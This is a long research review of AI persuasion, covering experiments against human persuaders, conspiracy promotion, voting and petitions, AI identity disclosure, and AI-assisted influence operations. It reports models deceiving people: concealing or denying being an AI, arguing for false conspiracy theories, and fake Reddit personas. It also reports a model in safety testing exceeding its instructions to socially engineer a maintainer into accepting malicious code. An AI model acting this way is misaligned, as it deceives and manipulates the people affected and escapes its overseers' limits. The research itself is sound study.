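| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary adults | £12 an hour, and £10 extra for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | £140 an hour, prizes of up to £1,000, a week to prepare | 6.9 | 5.9 |
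| 87 of the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | £24 an hour, the same prizes, a bonus for each conversation | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | £30 an hour, the same prizes and bonuses, eight hours of paid research, and their choice of issues | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI moved opinion by about 13 points, more than any of the groups of human persuaders. Of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments, none was clearly more persuasive than the average AI conversation. Among participants who started out opposed to a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

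These results are the best evidence so far on two of the seven severity criteria, the depth of change and the counterfactual effect. But the counterfactual effect depends on what the AI replaces. The gain is about 6 points per conversation if a campaign replaces its canvassers with chatbots, and 13 points if it could not have afforded canvassers and would otherwise have done nothing.

The humans also had some handicaps. They couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. They were strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, and a family doctor or an old friend might do better.

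### Why the lead disappeared at human speed

Forty-three of the debaters came back for a second attempt. They first spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also gave them feedback on how far each of their earlier conversations had moved people, and what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but became only about one point more persuasive, which could easily be chance. Compared with the AI in the same experiment, the debaters had trailed by 6.0 points before the coaching and trailed by 4.1 points after it. (The smaller lead of 4.6 in the table comes from pooling the experiments.)

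The AI normally replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers then held the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, give or take 1.7 points.

Slowing the AI and coaching the debaters both contributed to that tie. The AI lost 4.2 points when it was slowed, but it would probably still have been slightly ahead of the uncoached debaters.

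Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI normally wins because it gets more claims into a conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims at full speed and about 12 when slowed to human speed. Participants rated the slowed AI's arguments as weaker and said they learned less from it. Their sense of being understood also fell, but only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

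This explanation is incomplete, because the coached debaters in the study made only four or five checkable claims per conversation, yet did as well as the slowed AI, which made 12. Human debaters may persuade more with each claim. The experiment also changed speed and length together, so it can't show which mattered more. Much of the AI's advantage might disappear in a phone call, where both sides speak at about the same rate, but the experiment used only text.

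An earlier and much larger study had pointed to the same mechanism. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. They tested eight ways of instructing a model to persuade, including telling stories and appealing to people's moral values. Telling it to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion.

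Tailoring the arguments to each person, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. Size mattered somewhat more. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points. Additional training could matter more than either. The researchers trained a separate model to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose the replies of a small, freely available model. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o.

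This is a problem for capability thresholds because even if a developer holds back a frontier model that is too persuasive, a propagandist with modest resources may be able to build a model that is nearly as persuasive.

### The cost to accuracy

An automated fact-checker, which the researchers validated against human professionals, rated 81% of the models' claims in the 2025 study as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the most persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than an older GPT-4o, and a much larger share of its claims were inaccurate.

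From these results, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining all the most persuasive choices of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points. It would make 22 claims per conversation, of which about 30%, or six or seven, would be inaccurate. The average conversation in the study contained about one inaccurate claim.

The false claims seem to be a by-product of having to produce many relevant facts very quickly, because a model apparently runs short of true ones. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive.

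In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. Someone who receives 37 claims in 15 minutes can't realistically check them, so someone assessing process harm might object to the number of claims even if every one were true. But the experiments give only indirect evidence about process harm because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, studies of this kind have not tracked how often models use manipulative tactics.

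### Raising and lowering belief in conspiracy theories

If people can't tell true claims from false ones, a chatbot might promote a falsehood as easily as it corrects one. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in their favoured conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and that the effect lasted at least two months. But the experiment only tested a model arguing against conspiracy theories, so it didn't show whether a model could promote them as effectively.

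Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested both directions. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory that they were unsure about, and then assigned each of them to a model that argued either for it or against it. Almost all the theories were false. Belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, changed as follows:

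| Model | When it argued for the theory | When it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, then, arguing against a conspiracy theory was not consistently more persuasive than arguing for one. Participants even rated GPT-4o's arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted one. But large shifts in belief were more common when the unrestricted GPT-4o argued against a participant's theory (16% moved by at least 40 points) than when it argued for it (7%).

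Unlike the other new models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy theory that the researchers told it to promote, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 97% of the time. FAR.AI had found that Opus 4.6's predecessor almost never argued for openly harmful claims, but that safeguard seems not to have covered conspiracy theories.

The instruction to be accurate cut the harmful effect by about two-thirds and barely affected the useful one. This was partly because GPT-4o refused to make the case, or drifted into arguing the opposite, in about 15% of conversations. The instruction didn't remove the problem, because a model can mislead people with true statements. For instance, it can mention that a government once ran secret experiments on its citizens and leave out that nothing connects them to the theory under discussion. The instruction also doesn't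 protect against propagandists, who would leave it out.

Costello and colleagues also tested whether the damage was reversible. After promoting a theory, the unrestricted GPT-4o told participants that it had misled them and rebutted its own false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to almost 6 points below where it had started. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99%, then fell to 10%.

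That is good evidence on whether the effects can be reversed, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Everyone received the correction at once, from the same kind of source that had misled them. Outside a laboratory, it might come weeks later from a newspaper the person distrusts, or never. The experiment also comes closest to including an opposing voice. In the contests with debaters and canvassers, each participant heard only one persuader. In a real dispute over housing policy, both sides might have a chatbot, and their effects could largely cancel out.

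Such a contest may favour the truth. The researchers had people write a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. Arguments against the theories made people much less willing to share posts supporting them, while arguments in favour had little effect. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe.

### Ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 people from the policy experiments who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

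So most of the change fades within a year, but enough would probably remain after a week to matter in an election.

These figures describe what happens after a persuader stops, but a companion chatbot can keep going. None of these experiments followed people through weeks of persuasion by the same AI. Some participants had several conversations, but on different issues. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the AI Security Institute's work, described longer studies in which people increasingly sought an AI's company but enjoyed it less. Those findings concern attachment and leave open whether it makes people easier to persuade.

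### From opinions to acts

In the fourth experiment, the researchers measured behaviour through donations. They compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a conversation that typically lasted ten minutes, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 7p per person and the AI an extra 21p, more than three times as much. For every thousand people, the AI raised about £147 more than the canvassers. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they detected no effect of either the canvassers or the AI.

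Giving 21p from money just received is a real act, but it costs very little, so it is poor evidence about whether the same model could persuade anyone to hand over their savings.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, which tested whether conversations with AI models could get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Signing was free, but people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

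Surprisingly, changing people's minds had little to do with getting them to act, and the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Facts about the issue were among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, although they still worked. A mixture of all the strategies did best. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

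Suppose a chatbot talks to 1,000 people who already oppose a refugee hostel in their town. It changes nobody's opinion, but 200 more of them sign a petition to close the hostel. A test based on opinion ratings, such as the Shanghai lab's, would score the chatbot at zero. Similarly, counting claims may be a reasonable way to predict how far a model will move opinions, but these experiments give no reason to expect it to predict what people will do.

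Researchers can't ethically persuade people to stop taking insulin, but they could test persuasion on beneficial acts that require effort or discomfort. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest vaccination and dieting. If a chatbot could persuade reluctant people to get vaccinated, it would be reasonable to worry about what else it could persuade them to do.

The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) summarises two years of this research, covering dozens of studies and more than 80,000 participants. It also describes a case from the institute's own testing that average effects would not capture. In the summer of 2026, a model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its instructions and used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Like the health minister who cancels a vaccine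 order, such a maintainer makes decisions that affect many others. Experiments on members of the public reveal little about how easily people in such positions are persuaded.

### Whether people know that they are talking to an AI

The AI Security Institute's *RealityTest* measures whether an AI answers honestly when a person tries to find out if they are talking to a machine. The institute collected 3,152 questions from 784 people in 49 countries, who imagined being unsure in situations such as a customer service chat or an online date. Only 31% of the questions asked directly, as in "Are you an AI?" Others asked about the other party's life, such as whether they were married, or requested a video call.

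Even when asked directly, the 17 text models admitted to being an AI between 8% and 92% of the time, depending on the model. Adding one sentence that told them never to say so reduced the rate to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus, one of the most honest without that sentence, fell from nearly 90% to below 5%. In *Is This a Bot?*, Wynne found that all eight flagship models tested hid their identity when told to, and that seven claimed to be human without being told to if the task rewarded it.

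These results are directly relevant to whether people know what is influencing them and can refuse it, but they are much less informative about outcomes. Hackenburg and colleagues note that studies so far have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. A rule that chatbots must identify themselves, like the one now in force in the EU, may therefore uphold people's right to know without doing much to protect them from being persuaded.

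### The covert experiment on Reddit

All the people in these experiments had agreed to take part, and the researchers paid them. The experiments therefore don't show whether anyone would spend 14 minutes discussing housing policy with a chatbot without being paid. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) doubts that persuasive ability translates easily into influence on the world.

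The closest thing to a field test was on r/ChangeMyView, the forum whose posts OpenAI used to test its models. Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted well over a thousand AI-written comments there from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people. For some comments, they first used a model to guess the age, sex, ethnicity and politics of the person they were replying to, based on that person's earlier posts. Users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. According to the researchers' draft, the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones.

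The setting was more realistic than in any of the paid experiments. People chose whether to read the comments, and other replies competed for their attention. But people who post there have asked to be challenged, and direct replies have to disagree with the original post, so few people argued against the AI. A delta also shows only that someone said they had changed their view, not how long the change lasted or what they did next.

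It is also unclear what changed users' minds. Some of the accounts claimed personal experience that no AI could have. One posed as a rape survivor, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. If a user changed their mind because a supposed survivor had told them something painful, the lie contributed as much as the argument did.

The researchers had not asked anyone's permission, and the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. In one prompt, they falsely told the model that the users had consented. The university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. Reddit threatened legal action, the university issued a formal warning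 to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish its results.

Costello and colleagues also had a model lie to people, but their participants, unlike the Reddit users, had signed up for a study and learned the truth before they left. If manipulation is defined as hidden influence, the Reddit experiment was manipulation whether or not a comment earned a delta.

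## From persuasive conversations to election results

In text conversations about British policy, AI moved opinions nearly twice as far as professional canvassers did. How much that matters in an election depends partly on how many votes canvassers win, and the best estimate for American general elections is close to zero.

### Why campaigns persuade so few voters

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments on American campaigns with nine new ones. In a typical field experiment, a real campaign contacts a random selection of voters, and researchers compare their choices with those of similar voters it did not contact. For contact in the last two months before a general election, the best estimate was that it persuaded one voter in 800. The highest estimate consistent with the data was one in 175.

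Inattention can't fully explain this. In Kalla and Broockman's own experiments, canvassers stood on the doorstep and talked to voters about the issue each voter had just named as most important, and nearly all of these experiments also found no effect on votes. The researchers instead suggest three reasons:

- *Party loyalty.* Most American voters already agree with their party on the issues they care about, so new information rarely gives them a reason to switch.
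- *Familiarity.* After weeks of news coverage, voters have already heard most of what a campaign could tell them and have kept what they want to keep.
- *Competing messages.* A canvasser can make healthcare seem like the most important issue for an evening, but the other side will soon bring up taxes.

Campaigns do better where these obstacles are weaker. When campaigns contacted voters more than two months before a general election, support moved by about 2 percentage points when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect had disappeared when they measured again. In ballot measures, where voters choose a policy without a party label to guide them, the average effect was about 3 points. A campaign can occasionally win votes late in a general election if the opponent holds unusually unpopular positions and the campaign spends heavily to find the few voters who might care.

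Online advertising has a similar record. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed political ads from some users' feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. In samples of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, they detected no effect on turnout or on how people felt about the candidates. But ads are cheap, so they can be worth buying even if they have very little effect. According to a summary of the study for the Cato Institute, social media ads gain at most 30 net votes per $1,000 (at least $33 per vote), compared with 6 for television (about $167 per vote).

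Canvassers moved policy opinions by 7 points in an experiment, but canvassing wins almost no votes late in a general election. A chatbot twice as persuasive might not win many either. It would have more room to change votes in a referendum.

### AI conversations before three national elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots on voters during real campaigns. In late 2024, more than 2,300 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100. Each then talked to a model that argued for one of the two candidates, and rated their preference again. The researchers told the model which candidate the person preferred and instructed it to be positive, respectful and factual. They ran similar experiments with about 1,500 Canadians in the week before the April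 2025 election, and with about 2,100 Poles in the two weeks before the presidential election that May.

In conversations about policy, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump, according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. In Canada and Poland the shifts were about three times as large, at roughly ten points.

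| Country | Shift among the other side's supporters | People who changed their stated vote |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.3 to 3.9 points | About 1 in 25 |
| Canada | About 10 points | About 1 in 10 |
| Poland | About 10 points | About 1 in 10 |

The last column is more relevant to elections, because someone who moves from 90 to 86 on the scale still votes for Trump. David Rand, a senior author who also worked on the conspiracy theory experiments, gave these figures in The Star's *Studies* (2025) and warned that voting intentions are not votes. About a third of the American effect, or roughly one point on the scale, remained after a month.

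The American shifts were about four times as large as those measured for traditional ads in 2016 and 2020, but Rand called the American result "not a huge effect" in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. The largest shift was on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, which the team tested with about 500 people. This fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that campaigns persuade more people when there is no party label. Americans may also have moved less than Canadians and Poles because most already knew a lot about Trump. People who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade.

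As in the British experiments, citing facts made the model more persuasive. Preventing it from doing so reduced its effect by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. In all three countries, the models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. Rival campaigns could therefore give their chatbots the same instructions to be truthful and still mislead voters to different degrees.

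These results are more encouraging for a campaign than those of the field experiments, because the researchers got them shortly before elections in which voters had strong party loyalties. But they measured most of the effect right after the conversation. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). It still persuaded some of them, so warning voters that a chatbot is partisan may not protect them much.

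### What a persuaded voter costs

A campaign that wants to use a chatbot first has to find people willing to talk to it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) accounts for the cost of finding them. It begins with two survey experiments on 10,417 people, which compared chatbots with videos of human advocates and real campaign ads. One issue was whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The chatbot and a three-minute video by a teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. Across three issues, the chatbot did no better than ads of 30 to 60 seconds, and on one measure it did slightly worse.

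This seems to conflict with Lin and colleagues' finding that chatbots were four times as effective as ads. One explanation is that Chen and colleagues chose a video that had already proved unusually persuasive. Their chatbots also typically wrote under 300 words in the whole conversation, about as many as the AI in the 2026 contests with debaters wrote in a single reply. The chatbots' instructions emphasised listening and compassion, while later research found that facts work best.

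The team then tried to recruit people to talk to a chatbot:

| How they recruited people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Ads on Facebook's parent company, Meta | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta ads offering $1 for a conversation | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, the paid survey website | $2.39 | $48 |

The last column is based on an assumed lasting effect of 5 percentage points per conversation, or one extra supporter for every 20 conversations. For comparison, Chen and colleagues estimated that YouTube ads cost $100 per persuaded voter.

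The ranking depends heavily on how much of its laboratory effect each method is assumed to keep in real life. People at home look away from ads that participants in an experiment have to watch, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an ad's effect would survive outside the laboratory. The median answer was 14%, but the team used the lowest answer, 1%, because field experiments often find no effect. They assumed the chatbot would keep 100% of its effect. At 14%, ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. If the chatbot also kept only 14%, its cost would rise to between $340 and $530 per persuaded voter. The team acknowledges that it may have overstated the chatbot's effect, so its figures don't establish that chatbots are the cheaper option.

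Their finding about scale is better supported. Of 8,253 people who saw the ad offering $1, only 73 (about 0.9%) had a conversation in which they wrote at least two messages. If the ad reached 130 million American adults, it would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and, by the team's estimate, 57,000 votes. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, who would yield 5,500 votes.

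Suppose a campaign needs 10,000 extra supporters in one state. At $48 to $74 each, they would cost at most $740,000, which a serious campaign could afford. But it would need 200,000 conversations, and if 0.9% of the people the ad reached had one, the ad would have to reach more than 22 million people. Few states have that many residents, so the number of voters would usually limit such a campaign before its budget did.

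### From conversations to votes

Suppose 10 million people vote in an election, about 5 million of them favour candidate A, and A is ahead of B by 20,000 votes. B's campaign runs a chatbot. If each person it wins over switches from A to B, the margin changes by

$$2 \times 5{,}000{,}000 \times \text{share who talk} \times \text{share who switch} \times \text{share of switches that last}$$

Each switch changes the margin between the candidates by two votes, while a supporter of A who stayed at home would change it by one. The table is based on the switching rates that Lin and colleagues found, and on the assumption that a third of switches last if the conversation takes place a month before the vote.

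| Scenario | Share of A's supporters who talk | Share who switch | Share of switches that last | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ads recruit people a month early | 1% | 1 in 25 | One third | About 1,300 |
| The same, the day before the vote | 1% | 1 in 25 | All | 4,000 |
| The same, in an electorate that is easier to persuade | 1% | 1 in 10 | All | 10,000 |
| A popular assistant favours B a month early | 20% | 1 in 25 | One third | About 27,000 |
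| A popular assistant favours B the day before, in the easier electorate | 20% | 1 in 10 | All | 200,000 |

B wins only in the last two scenarios. The share of people who talk to the chatbot has the widest range of the three inputs, from 1% to 20%, and persuasion experiments usually fix it at 100%.

The opposing campaign can also use a chatbot. In the last scenario, suppose A's campaign has an equally persuasive one that reaches 15% of B's supporters. It wins back 150,000 of the 200,000 votes, and B still wins. If it reached 20%, the two chatbots' effects would cancel out and A would keep the original lead of 20,000 votes.

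These estimates may still be too high, because they assume that people respond at home as they do in a study. If the effect at home were only 14% as large, the last scenario without a rival chatbot would move the margin by 28,000 votes, and B would win narrowly. A would win in every other scenario. However, the experts gave the 14% figure for video ads, and people who choose to question a chatbot are probably paying more attention than people waiting for a video to start.

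Much less persuasion could change the result of a very close election. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about 6 million. Under the first row's assumptions, a chatbot could have changed that margin by about 800 votes. But a rainstorm or a confusing ballot paper could also have changed it by that much, and nobody can know far in advance which election will be so close.

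### What happened in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns in the American midterm elections of November 2026 spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. Political ad spending of all kinds had passed $7 billion for the cycle by late October (Wesleyan Media Project, *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races*, 2026), so AI-generated ads accounted for less than 3% of the total.

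Dale Leal (2026) notes in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that no federal rule covers AI in political ads. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, describes research that found more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no notice that they contained AI material.

Some campaigns also had chatbots text voters, which is much closer to what the experiments tested. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that imitate a candidate's way of speaking and hold thousands of personalised conversations at once. The bots also record what each voter wants, and campaigns use this to shape later messages. Ace Parsi, a Democrat who used such chatbots while running in heavily Republican West Virginia, told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026) that he was "pretty against AI" but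 saw them as another way to make people feel heard. People in the political texting business disagree about whether AI will transform campaigning or just produce more annoying texts.

A persuasive chatbot's effect on an election depends partly on how many voters use it and for how long, and the one published response rate is low. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in which 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to the chatbot. Of those, between 10% and 20% stayed for an hour or more. If the campaign had texted 100,000 people, 1,700 would have replied and at most 340 would have stayed that long. Even if one in ten of those 340 changed their vote, the campaign would have gained 34 votes. Chen and colleagues had much the same problem with their Meta ad.

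### The dispute over real-world influence

Tadepalli thinks the experiments are misleading about real-world influence because participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly and treat the AI as a trusted source. Tadepalli calls this "easy-mode persuasion". A canvasser, by contrast, has to say something interesting before the door closes. Simon also describes persuasiveness as the "easy" part, and thinks it is difficult to get someone's attention and harder still to change a view they have already formed.

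As evidence, Tadepalli points out that Republicans bought most of the AI ads and lost badly, and that campaigns admitted the ads weren't very effective. The polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. If AI had produced a late swing towards the Republicans, they should have done better than the polls predicted.

This is reasonable evidence against an effect of several points but weak evidence against a small one, because a polling error of four points could easily hide an AI effect of a tenth of a point. The Republicans might also have lost by more without the ads. Most of the money went to videos, while the experiments that worry people are about conversations. The low response to texts is better evidence for the sceptics, since it bears directly on whether chatbots can get people to have those conversations.

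Persuasion can decide a close election even when its effect is hard to detect in a well-designed experiment. By the usual statistical standards, a campaign would need about 300,000 people, half of whom it left alone, to detect a half-point effect on votes. Kalla and Broockman's most optimistic estimate, one voter in 175, is slightly larger than that. Across 10 million voters it comes to about 57,000, enough to decide a close race, yet it is consistent with their conclusion that the average effect is practically zero.

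Another reply is that campaigns have only just started using AI. They spent almost nothing on AI ads in 2024, and early users of a new medium often use it badly. Chen and colleagues expected the risk to grow as models improved and more people used them. This is plausible, but better models won't by themselves get more people to respond to campaign texts.

The strongest reply to the sceptics is that people already ask chatbots questions, including political ones. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users for six leading chatbots in March 2025, and more than a billion people now use AI. Someone who asks an assistant which candidate would lower their rent has already given it their attention and perhaps their trust, so the sceptics' main obstacle, that a campaign has to interrupt voters, mostly disappears. Tadepalli's argument covers campaigns and social media, and explicitly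 excludes an AI that controls a platform and manipulates its recommendations.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) tries to combine the two kinds of evidence. Linch considers AI at least as persuasive as professionals in laboratory conversations, but his best guess is that AI's overall persuasive ability falls between that of the median person and that of the median professional, such as a salesperson or a diplomat. The overall estimate is lower partly because Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include attracting attention, building relationships and inventing ideologies, and partly because AI has had so little visible effect on the world.

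Linch also gives a reason experiments might underestimate how persuasive AI is. In OpenAI's tests, raters placed GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of replies on r/ChangeMyView. When the Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts on the forum itself, the accounts reached about the 98th percentile of users. The two tests measured different things, but the secret accounts, like a dishonest campaign, could also lie about who they were, which an ethical experiment would rarely allow.

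Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments. That seems right for campaigns that have to seek out voters, since only one or two people in a hundred responded in two separate attempts. It is less convincing for assistants that people already consult, because nobody has yet run a comparable test with them.

### When a shift becomes severe

A changed election result is the most obvious sign of severe harm, but secret ballots make it nearly impossible to prove which votes a chatbot changed. In the scenario where an assistant moves the margin by 27,000 votes, it switches about 13,000 of 10 million voters, or 0.13%, which is too few for any opinion poll to detect.

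The size of a shift matters mainly relative to the expected margin. Referendums need particular attention because voters have no party label to guide them, and because the results can be harder to reverse than those of an election for a four-year term.

Whether the influence is one-sided matters as much as its size. A campaign can respond to a rival's chatbot by buying a similar one, but it can't easily compete with a slanted assistant that millions of people already use, because the assistant's owner decides what it tells them. AI ads were also one-sided, with Republicans accounting for 90% of them, but they were a small part of all advertising and Democrats were free to buy the same tools.

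Concealment does further harm to the electoral process, though it may not win many more votes. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot that claimed to be human was no more persuasive than one that said it was an AI. Hiding who controls a chatbot is more serious than hiding that it is an AI, because people then can't allow for the controller's interests or look for the other side's case. If many voters rely on a chatbot that secretly works for one party, the election is seriously flawed even if that party would have won anyway.

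It therefore makes sense to call electoral persuasion severe when it is hidden, mostly one-sided and large enough that its effect could plausibly exceed the margin of victory, even without proof that it did. A secretly partisan assistant with millions of users would meet this standard, but the text-message chatbots of 2026 would fall far short. Outside researchers could test an assistant for hidden partisanship before an election by asking it the same questions about each candidate and comparing the answers.

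## Coordinated influence campaigns and Romania's annulled election

In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election, largely because of a hidden campaign on TikTok. Such campaigns are called influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway a public while hiding who is behind them. Their organisers can make a candidate or an opinion look popular rather than win people over one conversation at a time, as a chatbot does.

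### How a false crowd persuades

In an influence operation, someone secretly controls or pays the accounts. Many of the accounts use false identities, and they like and share one another's posts to make them look popular. By contrast, a thousand people who post the same slogan on the same day may simply agree with it. If a trade union openly emailed them the slogan, their posts are coordinated, but they are still real people who mean what they post. In some campaigns, fake or paid accounts start a trend that real supporters then join.

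A false crowd can change minds without a good argument because it is often sensible to trust the majority. Suppose 101 residents of a town each have a 60% chance of being right about whether a bypass will reduce traffic. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if one person runs all 101 accounts under different names, readers can't tell that they are seeing only one person's opinion, which is no evidence if he is lying.

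*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha et al., 2025) argues that people adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence. False popularity might also change someone's vote without changing their opinion. For example, someone who likes an outsider candidate but thinks he has no chance may vote for him after seeing thousands of apparent supporters.

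### The Breakout Scale

Investigators who discover an operation while it is running can't poll its audience, and they rarely know what its organisers want. Ben Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* (2020), a paper for the Brookings Institution, therefore ranks operations by how far their messages travel from where the organisers planted them. A breakout occurs when a message spreads into a new community.

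| Category | How far the message spreads | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Accounts attacking Polish protesters posted 15,000 tweets within minutes in 2017, and the campaign died within hours |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without a breakout | A pro-Chinese network ran hundreds of accounts on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but only its own accounts reacted |
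| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory, before the press covered it |
| Four | Mainstream media | Reuters briefly reported a false story about Qatar's World Cup from a fake Iranian-run website |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians | The actor Woody Harrelson shared a false claim linking 5G to COVID-19 |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Russia's theft of Democratic Party emails in 2016 led senior party staff to resign |

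Operations rarely stay in Category Three for long, because a story that spreads across several platforms soon attracts journalists. Nimmo considers it crucial to expose an operation at that point, before it reaches a much larger audience.

The scale measures how far a campaign spreads, not whether it changes minds. In 2016, Russian operatives organised two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged people to bring guns, which put the operation in Category Six. Fewer than a dozen people came to one rally and about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo defends the high rating because investigators would have needed to act urgently if they had found the plan beforehand, but the rating is far too high as a measure of the harm done.

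The scale can also underrate a quiet operation. If five fake experts persuaded a health minister to cancel a vaccine order, the message might never spread beyond one email thread. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 conference paper, similarly finds that the scale suits operations meant to go viral but is limited for others.

A policy response is also enough to put an operation in Category Six, which matters for Romania. A government that overreacts to a trivial campaign therefore raises the campaign's rating.

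### Two operations that used AI

AI developers now publish reports on influence operations caught using their models. In June 2025, OpenAI described a Chinese operation it called Sneer Review, which used ChatGPT to write posts for several platforms and replies to those posts. It produced comments criticizing a Taiwanese video game, then an article claiming that the game had provoked a backlash. Few real users seem to have responded, so the operation belongs in Category Two. Nimmo, who by then investigated such operations for OpenAI, said that AI had not generally brought them more engagement.

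Anthropic had reported a more ambitious case that April. A commercial operation ran more than 100 fake personas on X and Facebook for political clients. Its organisers used Claude to write comments and decide whether each persona should like, share, answer or ignore a post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. The campaign therefore falls in Category Two, or Three if real users spread the messages to new communities on both platforms. The organisers seem to have wanted lasting relationships rather than viral posts, so the low category doesn't show that they failed.

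### AI swarms

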